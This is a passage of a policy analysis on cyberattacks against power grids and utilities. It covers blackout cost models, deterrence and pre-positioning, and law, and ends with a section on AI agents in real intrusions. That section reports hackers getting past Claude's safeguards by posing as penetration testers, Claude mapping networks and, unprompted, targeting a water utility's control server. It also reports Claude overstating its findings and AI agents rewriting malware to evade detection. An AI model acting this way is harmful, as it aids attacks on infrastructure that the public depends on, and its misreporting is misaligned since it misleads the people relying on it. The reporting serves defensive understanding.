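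A large number of sites is less of an obstacle to attackers when the sites are alike, as in the July 2026 attacks on American water systems. Those failures stayed local. Standard equipment in a power grid would also make it easier to reach many sites with one method, but there the failures could combine.

The spread of solar panels and batteries makes a widespread shutdown harder in some ways and easier in others. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), an American research laboratory, argues that dispersed generation increases the number of targets an adversary must disrupt to cause a blackout. It also describes how companies called aggregators now combine and control the output of many small installations. Dispersed generation helps most when control is dispersed too, because an intruder in the systems of an aggregator, or of an inverter manufacturer with remote access, could reach thousands of installations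 through one company.

GovAI considers the $100 billion attack a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed around that scenario, because AI systems that enabled unskilled attackers to carry it out would probably pose more serious dangers in other areas. GovAI thinks it is unclear how better AI would affect the risk from the most capable states, since outside an active conflict the prospect of retaliation appears to restrain them more than a lack of ability does.

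### Why the cost estimates differ

In the Lloyd's scenario, 93 million people lose power in 15 states and Washington, DC. The estimated cost to the American economy ranges from $243 billion in the mildest version to $1,024 billion in the most extreme. GovAI's blackout affects slightly more people and costs $100 billion. Most of the difference in cost comes from how long the outage lasts and which losses the researchers counted.

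In the table below, the time without power is an average that allows for the gradual return of supply. The person-days are the first two columns multiplied together and rounded.

| Case | People without power | Average time without power | Person-days | Direct cost | Lost output over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, 2003 | 50 million | At least 29 hours | 60 million | $4–10 billion | No estimate |
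| Lloyd's, mildest version | 93 million | 3.8 days | 350 million | $61 billion | $243 billion |
| Lloyd's, middle version | 93 million | 8.1 days | 750 million | $130 billion | $544 billion |
| Lloyd's, extreme version | 93 million | 13.8 days | 1,290 million | $223 billion | $1,024 billion |
| GovAI | About 100 million | About 7 days | 700 million | $100 billion in total damage | No separate estimate |

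The middle version is the closest match to GovAI's case, and its direct cost of $130 billion is not far from $100 billion. Direct cost per person-day is about $173 in all three Lloyd's versions, about $143 in GovAI's case, and between $66 and $166 for the 2003 blackout. The 2003 figure is the least certain because the outage lasted longer in some places. Knake puts it at four days, and a longer average would lower the cost per person-day.

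The headline figures of $243 billion and more are forecasts of economic output lost over five years. In the mildest version, 29.5 percent of the population has no power for 3.78 days, which is about 1.2 percent of the country's person-days in a quarter. The researchers assumed that consumption and labour productivity in the affected areas would fall by half, which gives a national shock of 0.61 percent. They added a shock to exports and a 5 percent fall in business confidence, and ran the result through an economic model. The assumed fall in confidence, which rises to 20 percent in the extreme version, rests more on judgement than measurement, so the five-year totals are much less reliable than the direct costs.

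For the British scenario, Kelly and colleagues estimated losses of £11.6 billion to £85.5 billion across the sectors of the economy, and £49 billion to £442 billion over five years. In both scenarios, the five-year figure is four to five times the shorter-term one. The same Cambridge centre produced both scenarios with similar methods, so they don't independently confirm each other.

Johansmeyer, who has worked in the insurance industry, finds the Lloyd's figures hard to reconcile with the past. The 2003 blackout affected 50 million people and cost less than $10 billion, while the mildest Lloyd's scenario affects fewer than twice as many people and costs more than 24 times as much. Duration explains part of the gap. The scenario has about six times as many person-days without power as 2003, and its direct cost is about six times the top estimate for that blackout. The remaining factor of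 four comes from counting losses over five years, and Johansmeyer's criticism does have force there.

Johansmeyer's more serious objection concerns the length of the outage. A study cited in the article found only 34 blackouts worldwide between 1965 and 2015 that lasted more than 100 hours, most of them caused by natural disasters. No past blackout has come near the losses that Lloyd's describes. This is good evidence that such an event is unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about a deliberate attack, because attackers, unlike storms, can choose their targets and interfere with repairs.

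Lloyd's called its scenario improbable and made it severe on purpose, as a stress test of whether insurers could survive a very bad year. GovAI instead started from a fixed amount of damage and asked how large a blackout would cause it. Specialists in grid security also disagree about which threats are most pressing. A Carnegie Mellon University team surveyed 18 of them and attributed their disagreements to inconsistent models of how an attack would work.

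Even after a blackout has happened, its cost can be hard to establish. Early estimates for the Iberian blackout ran from tens of millions of euros to €4.5 billion, a range of around a hundredfold.

### The $10 billion case

GovAI judges a $10 billion attack to be qualitatively easier than a $100 billion one, and thinks the lower figure may provide more useful warning thresholds for AI developers and governments. At GovAI's implied rate of $143 per person-day without power, $10 billion is about 70 million person-days, which could be 10 million people without power for a week or 50 million for about a day and a half. The second case is roughly the size of the 2003 blackout, which began with a fault on a transmission line in Ohio.

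An attacker aiming for $10 billion could therefore succeed with a cascade alone, without holding the grid down for a week or destroying transformers. The attack would still be very large. Seventy million person-days is more than 1,200 times the 2015 figure for Ukraine, and the Iberian blackout came to 42 million at most.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a state that wants less than a long, widespread shutdown. It wants an attack that it can launch quickly in a crisis to do billions of dollars of damage and shake public confidence, without making retaliation certain. The targets are a regional utility with around 500,000 customers and a much larger one with seven to nine million. At $143 per person per day, a week-long blackout of everyone the smaller utility serves would cost a little over $1 billion. To do billions of dollars of damage,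 the state would have to keep that utility down for longer, hit several utilities at once or attack the larger one.

### Smaller disruptions timed for a crisis

A government that wants to slow a military deployment by a few days might gain more by cutting the power or water to a port or a base when ships are due to load than by causing a national blackout. The nearest example is the power cut in Caracas during the American raid of January 2026, when Cyber Command reportedly turned the power off and on, according to CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*.

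Ports are vulnerable to power loss because their cranes, gates and customs systems use electricity. Kelly and colleagues estimated that their regional blackout would disrupt 40 to 55 percent of the freight passing through British ports. Disrupting one port would involve far fewer sites than causing that blackout, so the attacker would have less to coordinate and fewer footholds to keep hidden. Knake considers American bases' dependence on the public grid one reason an adversary might attack the grid.

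The smaller attack would also be difficult. A utility that has to restore one port can send every crew and mobile generator there, and ships can sometimes load elsewhere. Bases usually have backup generators. If service came back within six hours, as in Ukraine in 2015, a deployment that takes weeks would hardly be delayed. The foothold would also have to work on a particular day, which the attacker might not know until shortly before.

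A limited, well-timed disruption is easier to carry out than a widespread one and more useful for delaying military forces. An attacker who wanted to distract a government or undermine its public support, two motives that Knake lists, would need to cause trouble in many places at once. But Knake thinks an attack on the scale of the Lloyd's scenario would lead Americans to demand a forceful response, probably conventional military action.

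An attacker might also be unable to keep an attack small. Knake warns that an attack could easily do much more damage than its planners intended, partly because so many health and safety systems depend on electricity. A cut in the local supply to a port would probably stay local, but a failure on the high-voltage network could spread, and how far would depend on the condition of the grid that day.

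## What hidden access does for deterrence

Investigators, officials and journalists have described Chinese and Russian access to American utilities, and American access to Russia's grid. Yet there is no public record of any of the three countries blacking out another. One possible reason is deterrence, since a government that thinks its own cities might lose power has a reason not to start a conflict. But a government can also collect access for a war it expects to fight, in which case it gains most by keeping that access secret.

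### The case for mutual deterrence

The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work shaped Cold War nuclear strategy, separated brute force from the power to hurt. An army can take a hill by force whatever the defenders decide, while the power to hurt works through the fear of more pain, which can persuade a government to do something it would otherwise refuse. *Coercion and Cyberspace* (Gomez, 2018) draws on Schelling's point that people yield because of the threat of damage still to come. The power to hurt is therefore most useful while a state holds it in reserve.

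A blackout hurts in this sense because it leaves households without light, heat and eventually water, though it may do little to an army in the field. Suppose two governments can each shut down parts of the other's grid. Each expects that causing a blackout abroad would bring one at home, so neither does it.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in one respect. Missiles on a hidden submarine survive a surprise attack, so the victim can still strike back, but access to a foreign grid may be lost as soon as the other side starts looking for it. Neither government can be sure that its own access will work when needed.

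A government can respond to a blackout in other ways, though. The United States declared in 2011 that it might respond to a cyberattack with any necessary means, including military ones, so it could punish China for a blackout without having any access to China's grid. China has fewer ways to reach the American mainland. Lonergan and Poznansky (2023), in *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?*, suggest that China may try cyber coercion partly because it lacks alternatives, even if it doubts the attempt will succeed.

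One side may also be more exposed than the other. Richard Clarke and Robert Knake argued in 2010 that the United States depends so heavily on its networks that it ought to be the one deterred from large-scale cyberattacks.

### Punishment, denial, entanglement and norms

*Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2016/17), by the political scientist Joseph Nye, describes four means of discouraging a cyberattack. Purists would call only the first one or two deterrence, but Nye considered that dispute mainly semantic.

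Deterrence by punishment means threatening to make an attacker suffer. Possible responses range from diplomatic protest to sanctions, cyberattacks, and military or even nuclear force. All of them depend on attribution, which means establishing who carried out an operation and how certain that finding is.

Nye points out that three audiences need different amounts of proof. The victim's government wants high confidence before it retaliates, but it can use spies and intercepted messages as well as computer evidence. The attackers know what they did but can't know how much the victim has worked out. The public may want to see evidence that the government would rather keep secret. Deterrence mostly concerns the attacker, so it can work even if nobody could prove the case in court.

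Deterrence by denial discourages attacks by making them unlikely to succeed or achieve much. It works against any attacker because it does not depend on attribution. Nye counts the ability to recover as part of denial, and suggests that Japan might have judged the attack on Pearl Harbor differently if it had understood how well the United States could recover. An attacker gains little by shutting down a water plant that the town can restart within 90 minutes, as Braham did in July 2026.

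Entanglement means that the attacker would share the damage. Nye's example is a Chinese attack on the American grid, which would hurt China too because the two economies depend on each other. Chinese leaders weighed a similar tradeoff in 2009, when the army urged the government to sell some of its dollar holdings to punish the United States for arms sales to Taiwan. The central bank objected that this would be expensive for China, and the government agreed. Entanglement would hardly restrain North Korea, which trades little. It may also restrain China less now than when Nye wrote, because China and the United States have since fought a trade war.

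Norms discourage attacks by damaging the attacker's reputation. They need some attribution, since an unknown attacker has no reputation to lose.

Nye did not conclude that deterrence explains the absence of a large blackout. When an attack doesn't happen, there is little evidence of why, and a government may hold back because it sees no benefit, doubts that its access would work, or never intended to attack. Nye quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay's view that deterrence works where it is needed most and usually fails elsewhere. The record of small, frequent attacks and no national blackout is consistent with that view.

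Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, worried less about China than about weaker states with nothing to lose. If Iran was responsible for the July 2026 attacks on American water systems, they suggest that the threat of punishment did not deter such a state, although a war was already under way.

### A threat that has to stay secret

A government can show a rival its missiles without weakening them, but if it reveals its access to a power company's network, the company can remove that access the same day.

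Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, set out the problem with the help of the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks and then tells no one about it. The machine would work, but it deters nobody. A government with a secret weapon has three options:

- It can stay silent, which keeps the weapon effective but discourages no one.
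- It can announce the weapon without proof, and the rival may not believe it.
- It can demonstrate the weapon, which makes the threat believable and teaches the rival how to defeat it.

In the 1960s the United States kept secret how well it could track Soviet missile submarines. A spy ring revealed this to the Soviets, who took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover part of their lost tracking ability.

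Green and Long advise governments to ask whether a capability is unique and whether the rival could easily counter it before revealing it. In the early 1980s the United States reportedly had a method of interfering with Soviet military communications that the Soviets could have fixed cheaply, so it had good reason to say nothing. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the United States published intercepted radio traffic from the Soviet air defences. It had other ways to listen, and changing the whole system would have been expensive for the Soviets. *Conceal or Reveal?*, a later article by Green and Long, similarly concludes that in long peacetime rivalries, states are more likely to signal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and when the other side may be unable to counter it.

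By this test, a government should keep a single foothold secret, because the utility can easily close it. The general ability to break into utilities is harder to counter. The United States has thousands of them, many with few security staff, and evicting an intruder from one does little to protect the others. A government could let its rival learn that it can get into such networks without saying which ones it is in. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends this approach for weapons in general, revealing what the armed forces can do while hiding how they do it.

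Deception can help too. Green and Long describe how, in the 1980s, the United States let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft worked but fed them false technical details.

Nye asked whether Russia and China meant Americans to find their malware in the American grid, as a reminder of what they could do, but noted that such sophisticated states often hide better when they want to. Volt Typhoon probably did not want to be found, since it has gone to great trouble to hide, using relay chains that disappear after each session. American agencies revealed the intrusions, which gave China some of the benefit of a public demonstration without its choosing to make one, although it lost footholds at the utilities that found them.

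### What cyber coercion has achieved

Coercion includes both deterrence and compellence, and compellence means pressing someone to change what they are already doing. According to Lonergan and Poznansky, a coercive threat requires the target to understand what the other side wants and what will happen if it refuses. The target must also believe that the threat is real, expect the pain to outweigh the benefit of refusing, and trust that giving in will end the danger.

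Hidden access to a grid makes it hard to meet all of these conditions. The problem of proof makes the threat harder to believe, and the attacker's promises may be even harder to trust. A government that withdraws its troops can let the other side watch them go, but one that promises to leave a power company's network can't prove that it kept no other way in. The victim would have to keep searching even after giving in, which makes giving in less attractive.

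*The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017) concluded that cyber operations have limited power to coerce by themselves and are more useful alongside other means.

Valeriano and Jensen tested the idea in a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank that favours limited government. They examined 272 publicly documented cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only 11, about 4 percent, appeared to have won even a temporary political concession. Most of those 11 were long American counterespionage operations, usually against China or Russia. In all 11 cases, the state running the operation had also used diplomacy, sanctions or military threats.

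The 4 percent figure is good evidence that breaking into a rival's computers seldom compels the rival to back down, but it is weak evidence about deterrence, meaning whether fear of a blackout might make a government more cautious in a crisis. Valeriano and Jensen counted operations that states carried out, so their data would not include a government that held access in reserve and was never attacked. Most of the operations were spying or minor disruption, which few governments would expect to win concessions. The data would also miss any concessions made in secret.

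Other methods of coercion also often fail. Lonergan and Poznansky cite decades of sanctions on North Korea and the German bombing of London, and warn against holding cyber operations to a higher standard than bombs or embargoes.

### The Geneva meeting

In December 2024, about a dozen American and Chinese representatives met for half a day in Geneva and discussed the intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* (2025) describes the meeting, citing unnamed current and former American officials.

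The Americans spoke first and told the Chinese delegation that it did not seem to understand how dangerous it was to pre-position in civilian infrastructure, or how strongly the United States would view this as an act of war. They also wanted to convey that they doubted Xi Jinping and other leaders knew everything the hackers were doing.

Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in China's foreign ministry, then indicated that the intrusions resulted from American military support for Taiwan. No Chinese official said directly that China was responsible. Most of the American delegation took the remarks as a tacit admission and as a warning to stay out of a conflict over Taiwan. The article quoted Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, who thought an official would have said this only on instructions from the top of the government.

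The remarks fit what deterrence theory would predict. American agencies had already described Volt Typhoon in detail, so the Chinese side did not expose any foothold by alluding to it. Vague wording in a private meeting let Beijing hint at the threat while still denying it in public. Wang also linked the intrusions to a specific American policy, which a government trying to deter would need to do.

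The evidence calls for caution because everything known about the meeting comes from the American side, and the Americans themselves found the remarks ambiguous, as SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* also reported. Wang may have been complaining about Taiwan, as Chinese diplomats often do, without meaning to threaten anyone. Even if he was giving a warning, that doesn't show that China built the access for that purpose. A government caught preparing for war might well try to get some diplomatic use out of the access.

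There is no sign that China's warning worked. The State Department said afterwards that it had told Beijing it would act against malicious Chinese activity online. There is no sign that the American warning worked either, since Dragos found Volt Typhoon still attacking utilities through 2025. Ordinary diplomacy does not show whether either warning would restrain an American president or a Chinese leader during a crisis over Taiwan.

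### Access for fighting a war

The rival explanation is that China wants the access to win a war, or at least to slow the Americans down. The American intelligence agencies' 2023 threat assessment said that Beijing would almost certainly consider aggressive cyber operations against American infrastructure if it thought war was imminent. It listed the aims as impeding American decisions, causing panic and interfering with troop movements. Causing panic relies on the power to hurt, whereas delaying troops is brute force, which works even if no one is frightened.

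The agencies described all this as a way to deter American military action, so the two explanations, deterrence and delaying a deployment, overlap. But a state that wants to deter a rival needs the rival to know about the access before a war, while a state that wants to delay a deployment needs surprise. Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, summed up his department's rule in 2016 as revealing "for deterrence" and concealing "for war-fighting advantage". Volt Typhoon stayed hidden for years, which fits delay better. The Geneva remarks fit deterrence, but they came only after others had exposed the group.

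How a defender should respond depends on what the access is for. If it is mainly a threat, the United States can answer with threats of its own. If it is meant to delay a deployment, threatening punishment may work until China decides to fight but hardly at all afterwards, because a government that has accepted war with the United States has already accepted most of the punishment. Once China has decided to fight, the defender depends on denial.

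An attack meant to frighten the public could also backfire. Lonergan and Poznansky think Chinese attacks on American infrastructure would be as likely to unite Americans as to divide them.

### Persistent engagement

Some American strategists concluded that threats were the wrong tool for everyday hacking. Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett developed this argument most fully in their book *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022). Harknett had earlier disputed Nye's account in an exchange of letters, Harknett and Nye (2017), in *Is Deterrence Possible in Cyberspace?*

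They start from the fact that rivals' networks are always connected. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when no one attacks, but hackers from rival states are in contact every day, and each intrusion is usually too small to justify serious retaliation. On this reasoning, a state that waits and threatens will lose ground little by little, so it should instead operate continuously, disrupting hostile hackers and exposing their tools. Lonergan (2022), in the *SAIS Review of International Affairs*, summarises Fischerkeller's expectation that rivals will gradually learn from these encounters what each will tolerate. Fischerkeller calls the result an "agreed competition".

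Cyber Command adopted much of this thinking. Its April 2018 vision statement called for "persistent action" to contest adversaries. That August, President Trump let the military launch offensive operations with less consultation. Under President Obama, officials had to vet each operation across several agencies and weigh the risk of escalation.

Valeriano and Jensen opposed the change. In their data, rival states had mostly responded to cyber operations in proportion or not at all. They feared that a policy of striking first would frighten other governments into doing the same. They preferred stronger defences, shared intelligence and limited counterattacks on hackers already inside American networks.

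In his 2019 article *Deterrence in cyberspace* in The Strategist, Nye took a middle position, arguing that persistent engagement could strengthen deterrence by raising attackers' costs.

Experience with power and water systems since 2018 gives little support to either side. Volt Typhoon's oldest known footholds date from around 2019, so the group built up its access while the new doctrine was in force. But the escalation that critics feared has not followed. The doctrine is hard to judge because nobody outside the government knows how many intrusions Cyber Command stopped.

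Pre-positioning also shows the limits of agreed competition. At Geneva the Americans largely set aside Salt Typhoon, a huge Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies, because they saw it as the kind of spying the United States does too, but they called China's access to American infrastructure an unacceptable provocation. China has shown no sign of accepting that distinction, and reports of American code in Russia's grid suggest that the United States has not always observed it.

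### The cybersecurity dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel threatened. The second state arms in response, the first takes this as proof of hostility, and both end up less safe. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan argues that hacking is especially likely to create this dilemma.

Buchanan's argument begins with a government that wants only to defend itself. To learn what a rival's hackers are planning, it breaks into the rival's networks. This takes months, so it has to start long before any crisis. The rival finds the intruder but can't tell whether it is spying or preparing an attack, since the early steps are the same. Because a mistake could be disastrous, the rival assumes the intruder is preparing an attack and breaks into the first government's networks in return.

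Nye points out that a single line of code may separate a weapon from a harmless program. An intruder in a utility's network may be using a valid password and no suspicious code.

The dilemma is less severe where the target has little intelligence value. A government can plausibly say that it broke into a military headquarters to learn about an attack in advance, but that explanation would be hard to believe for the Littleton utility. This may be one reason the United States treated Volt Typhoon so differently from Salt Typhoon, though its own reported operations in foreign grids would look just as bad to the other side.

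Stronger basic defences, which Buchanan recommends, are one way out of this problem. A utility can evict intruders without knowing what they intended, and its defences threaten no one.

### Use it or lose it

Access does not last, because utilities repair flaws, replace computers and change passwords, and some of them find the intruder. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) quotes General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, as saying that guided bombs may be good for 5 to 15 years, while his tools "rarely last 6 months".

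Hidden access can disappear quickly. Suppose that each foothold has the same probability, s, of surviving any given month, so that on average a share s^t remains after t months. If s = 0.95, an intruder loses an average of one foothold in 20 each month. Half are gone after 13 or 14 months, and about 29 percent remain after 24 months. An attacker with 100 footholds who needs 60 of them at the same time falls below that number after about ten months.

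At this rate of loss, an intruder has to gain five footholds every month to keep 100. A group trying to keep its level of access steady would be expected to break in and steal passwords repeatedly, so Volt Typhoon's doing so is not evidence that an attack is near.

No one has published the true monthly survival rate, s. If half of an intruder's footholds lasted six months, s would be about 0.89, and only 6 percent would remain after two years. Volt Typhoon's footholds may last much longer because it relies largely on stolen accounts instead of special tools. It kept some access for at least five years. At a monthly rate of 0.95, fewer than 5 footholds in 100 would last that long, so either its rate was higher or it had entered many more networks than it kept. An intruder may also lose dozens of footholds at once, because one software update can close the flaw they all depend on.

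During a crisis, defenders search harder and the survival rate drops. The attacker then has to choose between striking while the access still exists and waiting to see whether war comes. Three quantities matter besides the survival rate:

- V is the value to the attacker of using all its footholds at the start of a war.
- p is the probability that war will come anyway.
- C is the net cost to the attacker of a war that its early strike starts and that would not otherwise have happened.

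Waiting costs the attacker a share 1 − s^t of its footholds, which matters only if war comes. The expected loss is p(1 − s^t)V, if the value of an attack is proportional to the number of footholds. An early strike risks a needless war, at an expected cost of (1 − p)C, if the strike is certain to start one. Striking early therefore pays when

p(1 − s^t)V > (1 − p)C

The table gives the largest C at which an early strike is still worthwhile. In the first case, the attacker waits one quiet month and loses 5 percent of its footholds. In the second, defenders remove half of the remaining footholds every week for four weeks, so the attacker loses 94 percent.

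| Probability that war comes anyway | Quiet month | Month of intensive searching |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.05 V | 0.94 V |
| 90 percent | 0.45 V | 8.4 V |
| 99 percent | 5 V | 93 V |

The prospect of losing access therefore justifies an early strike only if the attacker is also nearly sure that war is coming. A blackout that delays a deployment by a few days has some value to the attacker, but a war with a nuclear power could do it far more harm. If C is 20 times V, the attacker would have to put the chance of war above about 95 percent even if defenders were evicting half its footholds every week, and above 99.7 percent in a quiet month.

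The pressure comes mostly in the last days before a war, when leaders may be frightened, badly informed and inclined to think that fighting is unavoidable. They may also underestimate C. Senior American intelligence and military officials told Congress in 2017 that both sides in a future crisis would have an incentive to strike first. The model also implies that defenders should evict intruders in calm times if they can. At a 5 percent chance of war, even a search that removed 94 percent of the footholds would make a strike worthwhile only if the harm from the resulting war were less than a twentieth of V.

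Borghard and Lonergan give several reasons to expect restraint. A state may lack the access it wants when a crisis comes, since it can't quickly build a way into a well-protected target. The effects of an attack are uncertain and often limited. Using a foothold usually exposes it, and the state then loses whatever intelligence it was collecting there. Nye adds that an attacker may not be able to tell afterwards how much damage it did. A general who needs a port closed on a particular day therefore has good reason to prefer a weapon that does visible damage.

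They also argue that governments are unlikely to answer a cyberattack with military force, because such attacks usually do too little damage. That has been true so far. In Valeriano and Jensen's data, only 89 of the 272 operations brought a cyber response within a year, and 54 of those responses were minor, such as defacing a website. But none of these operations took place in a confrontation between major powers on the edge of war, and few affected anything like a power grid. A regional blackout could well bring a military response.

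### What international law says

The United Nations Charter bans the threat or use of force and allows self-defence against an armed attack, a higher threshold. Nye explains that a cyber operation's consequences, such as destruction, injury or death, determine whether it counts as an armed attack. A blackout that killed hospital patients or wrecked generators could qualify. Hidden access that has not been used almost certainly does not, regardless of what the American delegation at Geneva meant by "an act of war".

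The ban on threats is hard to apply to hidden access, because a threat normally has to reach the other side. A government that reveals its access to deter an adversary comes closer to making a threat in the legal sense. Even then, the International Court of Justice said in a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that a threat is unlawful only if using the threatened force would be unlawful. The ban therefore restricts a state that uses its access to deter more than one that keeps its access secret and prepares to fight.

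In July 2015 a UN group of government experts, which included all the states with significant cyber capabilities, also adopted a norm on infrastructure proposed by the United States. Under it, states should not conduct or knowingly support online activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its service to the public. The G20 leaders endorsed the experts' report. The norm is voluntary and applies in peacetime. In a war, the laws of armed conflict forbid deliberate attacks on civilian facilities, although a power station that supplies a military base may be a lawful target if the harm to civilians isn't excessive.

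Pre-positioning does not break the norm as the experts wrote it, because an intruder who holds a password and waits has not damaged a utility or impaired its service. If states ordered the attacks on Polish heat plants and American water systems, those attacks are much clearer violations.

A rule against shutting down a network arguably means little if states may still gain the access needed to do it. Intruders in a control network can also cause a failure by accident, and a utility that finds them may have to rebuild its whole network, as Littleton did. Governments disagree about whether merely entering a network in another country violates that country's sovereignty. Britain does not accept that a specific rule forbids it.

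*The Misleading Analogy of Cyberwar* (2026) argues that the idea of war is a poor fit for the actors and purposes in cyberspace, and much of the difficulty here does come from rules written for armies. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* (2025), from the British defence research institute RUSI, recommends that governments signal their red lines credibly while keeping some ambiguity about them, and that they respond faster to intrusions too small to count as force.

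A norm against pre-positioning itself would be hard to write. Nye thought that states could not realistically ban possessing particular programs, or even using them for spying, because no one could verify compliance. For this reason, the 2015 norm protects certain targets instead of banning certain weapons. A broader rule could forbid any unauthorised access to the control systems of civilian utilities. Investigators could then ignore intent and look only at where the intruder was. Such a rule would also require the United States and others to give up operations like those officials have described in Iran and Russia.

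## What AI agents have done in intrusions and in tests

AI agents have begun to do part of the work of breaking into networks, both in real intrusions and in tests on networks that researchers built as targets. The agents got further in the tests, where conditions were easier.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, found hackers using its coding agent against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic reported the campaign that November and attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

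The hackers broke the work into small tasks and assigned them to copies of Claude. The hackers got past its safeguards by claiming to be a security firm testing a client's defences. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. It mostly used publicly available security tools. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion.

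People made the most consequential decisions at those few points. They chose the targets, approved the move from searching a network to breaking into it, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. The percentage is therefore good evidence of how much labour the hackers saved, but weak evidence about whether the agent could have run the campaign without them.

Claude also overstated its findings, reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so someone had to check its results. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. A false report wastes some of a spy's time, but it could ruin an operation that has to open breakers on a particular night.

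Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that defenders use to recognise an intruder. Without them, other companies could not check the attribution or search their own networks for the group. Some researchers also suspected Anthropic of advertising its model. Anthropic could read the hackers' instructions to Claude, so its account of what the hackers and Claude each did deserves more trust than its attribution to China, for which it published little evidence.

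### An attempt on a Mexican water utility

The kinds of victim that Anthropic listed did not include utilities. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* (May 2026) describes the best-documented case of an AI model approaching a utility's control network. An unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, and the security company Gambit recovered a large collection of the intruder's files. One victim was Monterrey's water and drainage utility, which serves roughly five million people, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026).

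After entering the utility's office network in January 2026, the intruder told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that staff can use to monitor and control equipment, and that passes data between the control systems and the office network. The intruder had not asked Claude to look for control systems and showed no real knowledge of them. Claude identified the server as a valuable target, studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder reached the control network.

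Claude also wrote most of the intruder's tools. The largest was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, which Claude kept revising as parts of it failed. Another program, for directing hacked machines, went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data. Dragos found that the techniques were not new and that anyone could look them up, but estimated that AI had cut the time needed to build the tools from days or weeks to hours.

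The model sped up the search for a route from the office network to the control network, finding one within hours of the break-in. It then failed to get past a login page that asked for a single password, so it never began the later steps of learning how the plant works and disrupting it. Trying long lists of passwords also attracts attention, which patient groups such as Volt Typhoon avoid.

Dragos has a commercial interest in such warnings, but it also included points that it would have left out if it only wanted to frighten customers. It wrote that its investigations had found no hackers using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, and that current models offered no new abilities specific to control systems.

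### AI-written tools for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, American agencies warned that hackers were using AI to write tools against a widely used family of Siemens controllers. The warning is NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), which CISA, the FBI, the Energy Department and the EPA also signed. The hackers used public scanning services to find controllers exposed to the internet, and got in where passwords were weak or unchanged from the factory default. Their tools posed as ordinary monitoring software and could read and change a controller's memory and program. Some of the controllers at risk run safety functions.

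Energy and water were among the sectors the hackers targeted most. The agencies said the hackers were probably doing reconnaissance and preparing to disrupt infrastructure later. As with Volt Typhoon, the intent is inferred, but these hackers were working on the controllers themselves instead of in the office network. The agencies also reported that the hackers had written to the controllers' memory, which someone who only wanted information would have little reason to do.

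AI had a narrower role here than in Mexico. It wrote and revised the tools, but the agencies did not describe an agent that chose the victims or ran the operation. They said AI had "dramatically" reduced the expertise and time that such tools require, but gave no measurement. According to TechCentral.ie, Siemens said the advisory contained no new vulnerabilities. The tools exploit known flaws and poor settings, so a utility that has installed its updates and taken its controllers off the internet is at much lower risk from them.

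The agencies did not say who was responsible. A month earlier, federal agencies had warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were targeting controllers from several makers, including Siemens (Greig 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The Center for AI Safety reported that experts told Axios the same Iran-backed group was reasonably likely to be behind this activity and the July shutdown of a British power plant.

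Brian Proctor, whose company Frenos sells security testing for control systems, told Greig that the activity was "the first half of an effects operation" and that the second half would take little effort. The second half does take little effort in attacks that only stop controllers, as at the second Polish heat plant.

Damaging a machine takes more knowledge. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) summarises a review by the security company Kaspersky of about 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Few of them reached the machinery, and those that did differed mainly in whether the attacker understood it. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder locked a refrigeration system's valves open, and liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers took most of a week to rebuild the system.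 An AI-written tool that can change any value in a controller is of limited use to a saboteur who does not know which value matters. A model might also supply that knowledge, but public evidence that one has done so in a real attack is very weak.

### Other state-linked operations

LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies*, an October 2026 news story, summarises a report by the security company TrendAI on how hostile states use AI. In one Russian-linked spying campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, AI helped the hackers research targets, steal logins and move through networks. When security software detected their malware, AI agents rewrote it repeatedly until it was no longer detected. TrendAI found that people were still directing such campaigns.

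Hackers can also switch to another AI model. One intruder moved to a Chinese AI service when an American one became unreliable in the middle of an operation. CyberAv3ngers, the group that claimed the July attacks on American water systems, had used ChatGPT to ask about electricity grids and contractors in Jordan and about default passwords for industrial equipment.

With the help of AI, Chinese state-sponsored hackers now launch more than twice as many attacks as before, according to Taiwanese researchers whose findings Bloomberg reported and the Center for AI Safety summarised. They mostly use DeepSeek, a Chinese model that is cheap to run and seldom refuses requests. The figure counts attempts, so it does not show how many more networks they entered.

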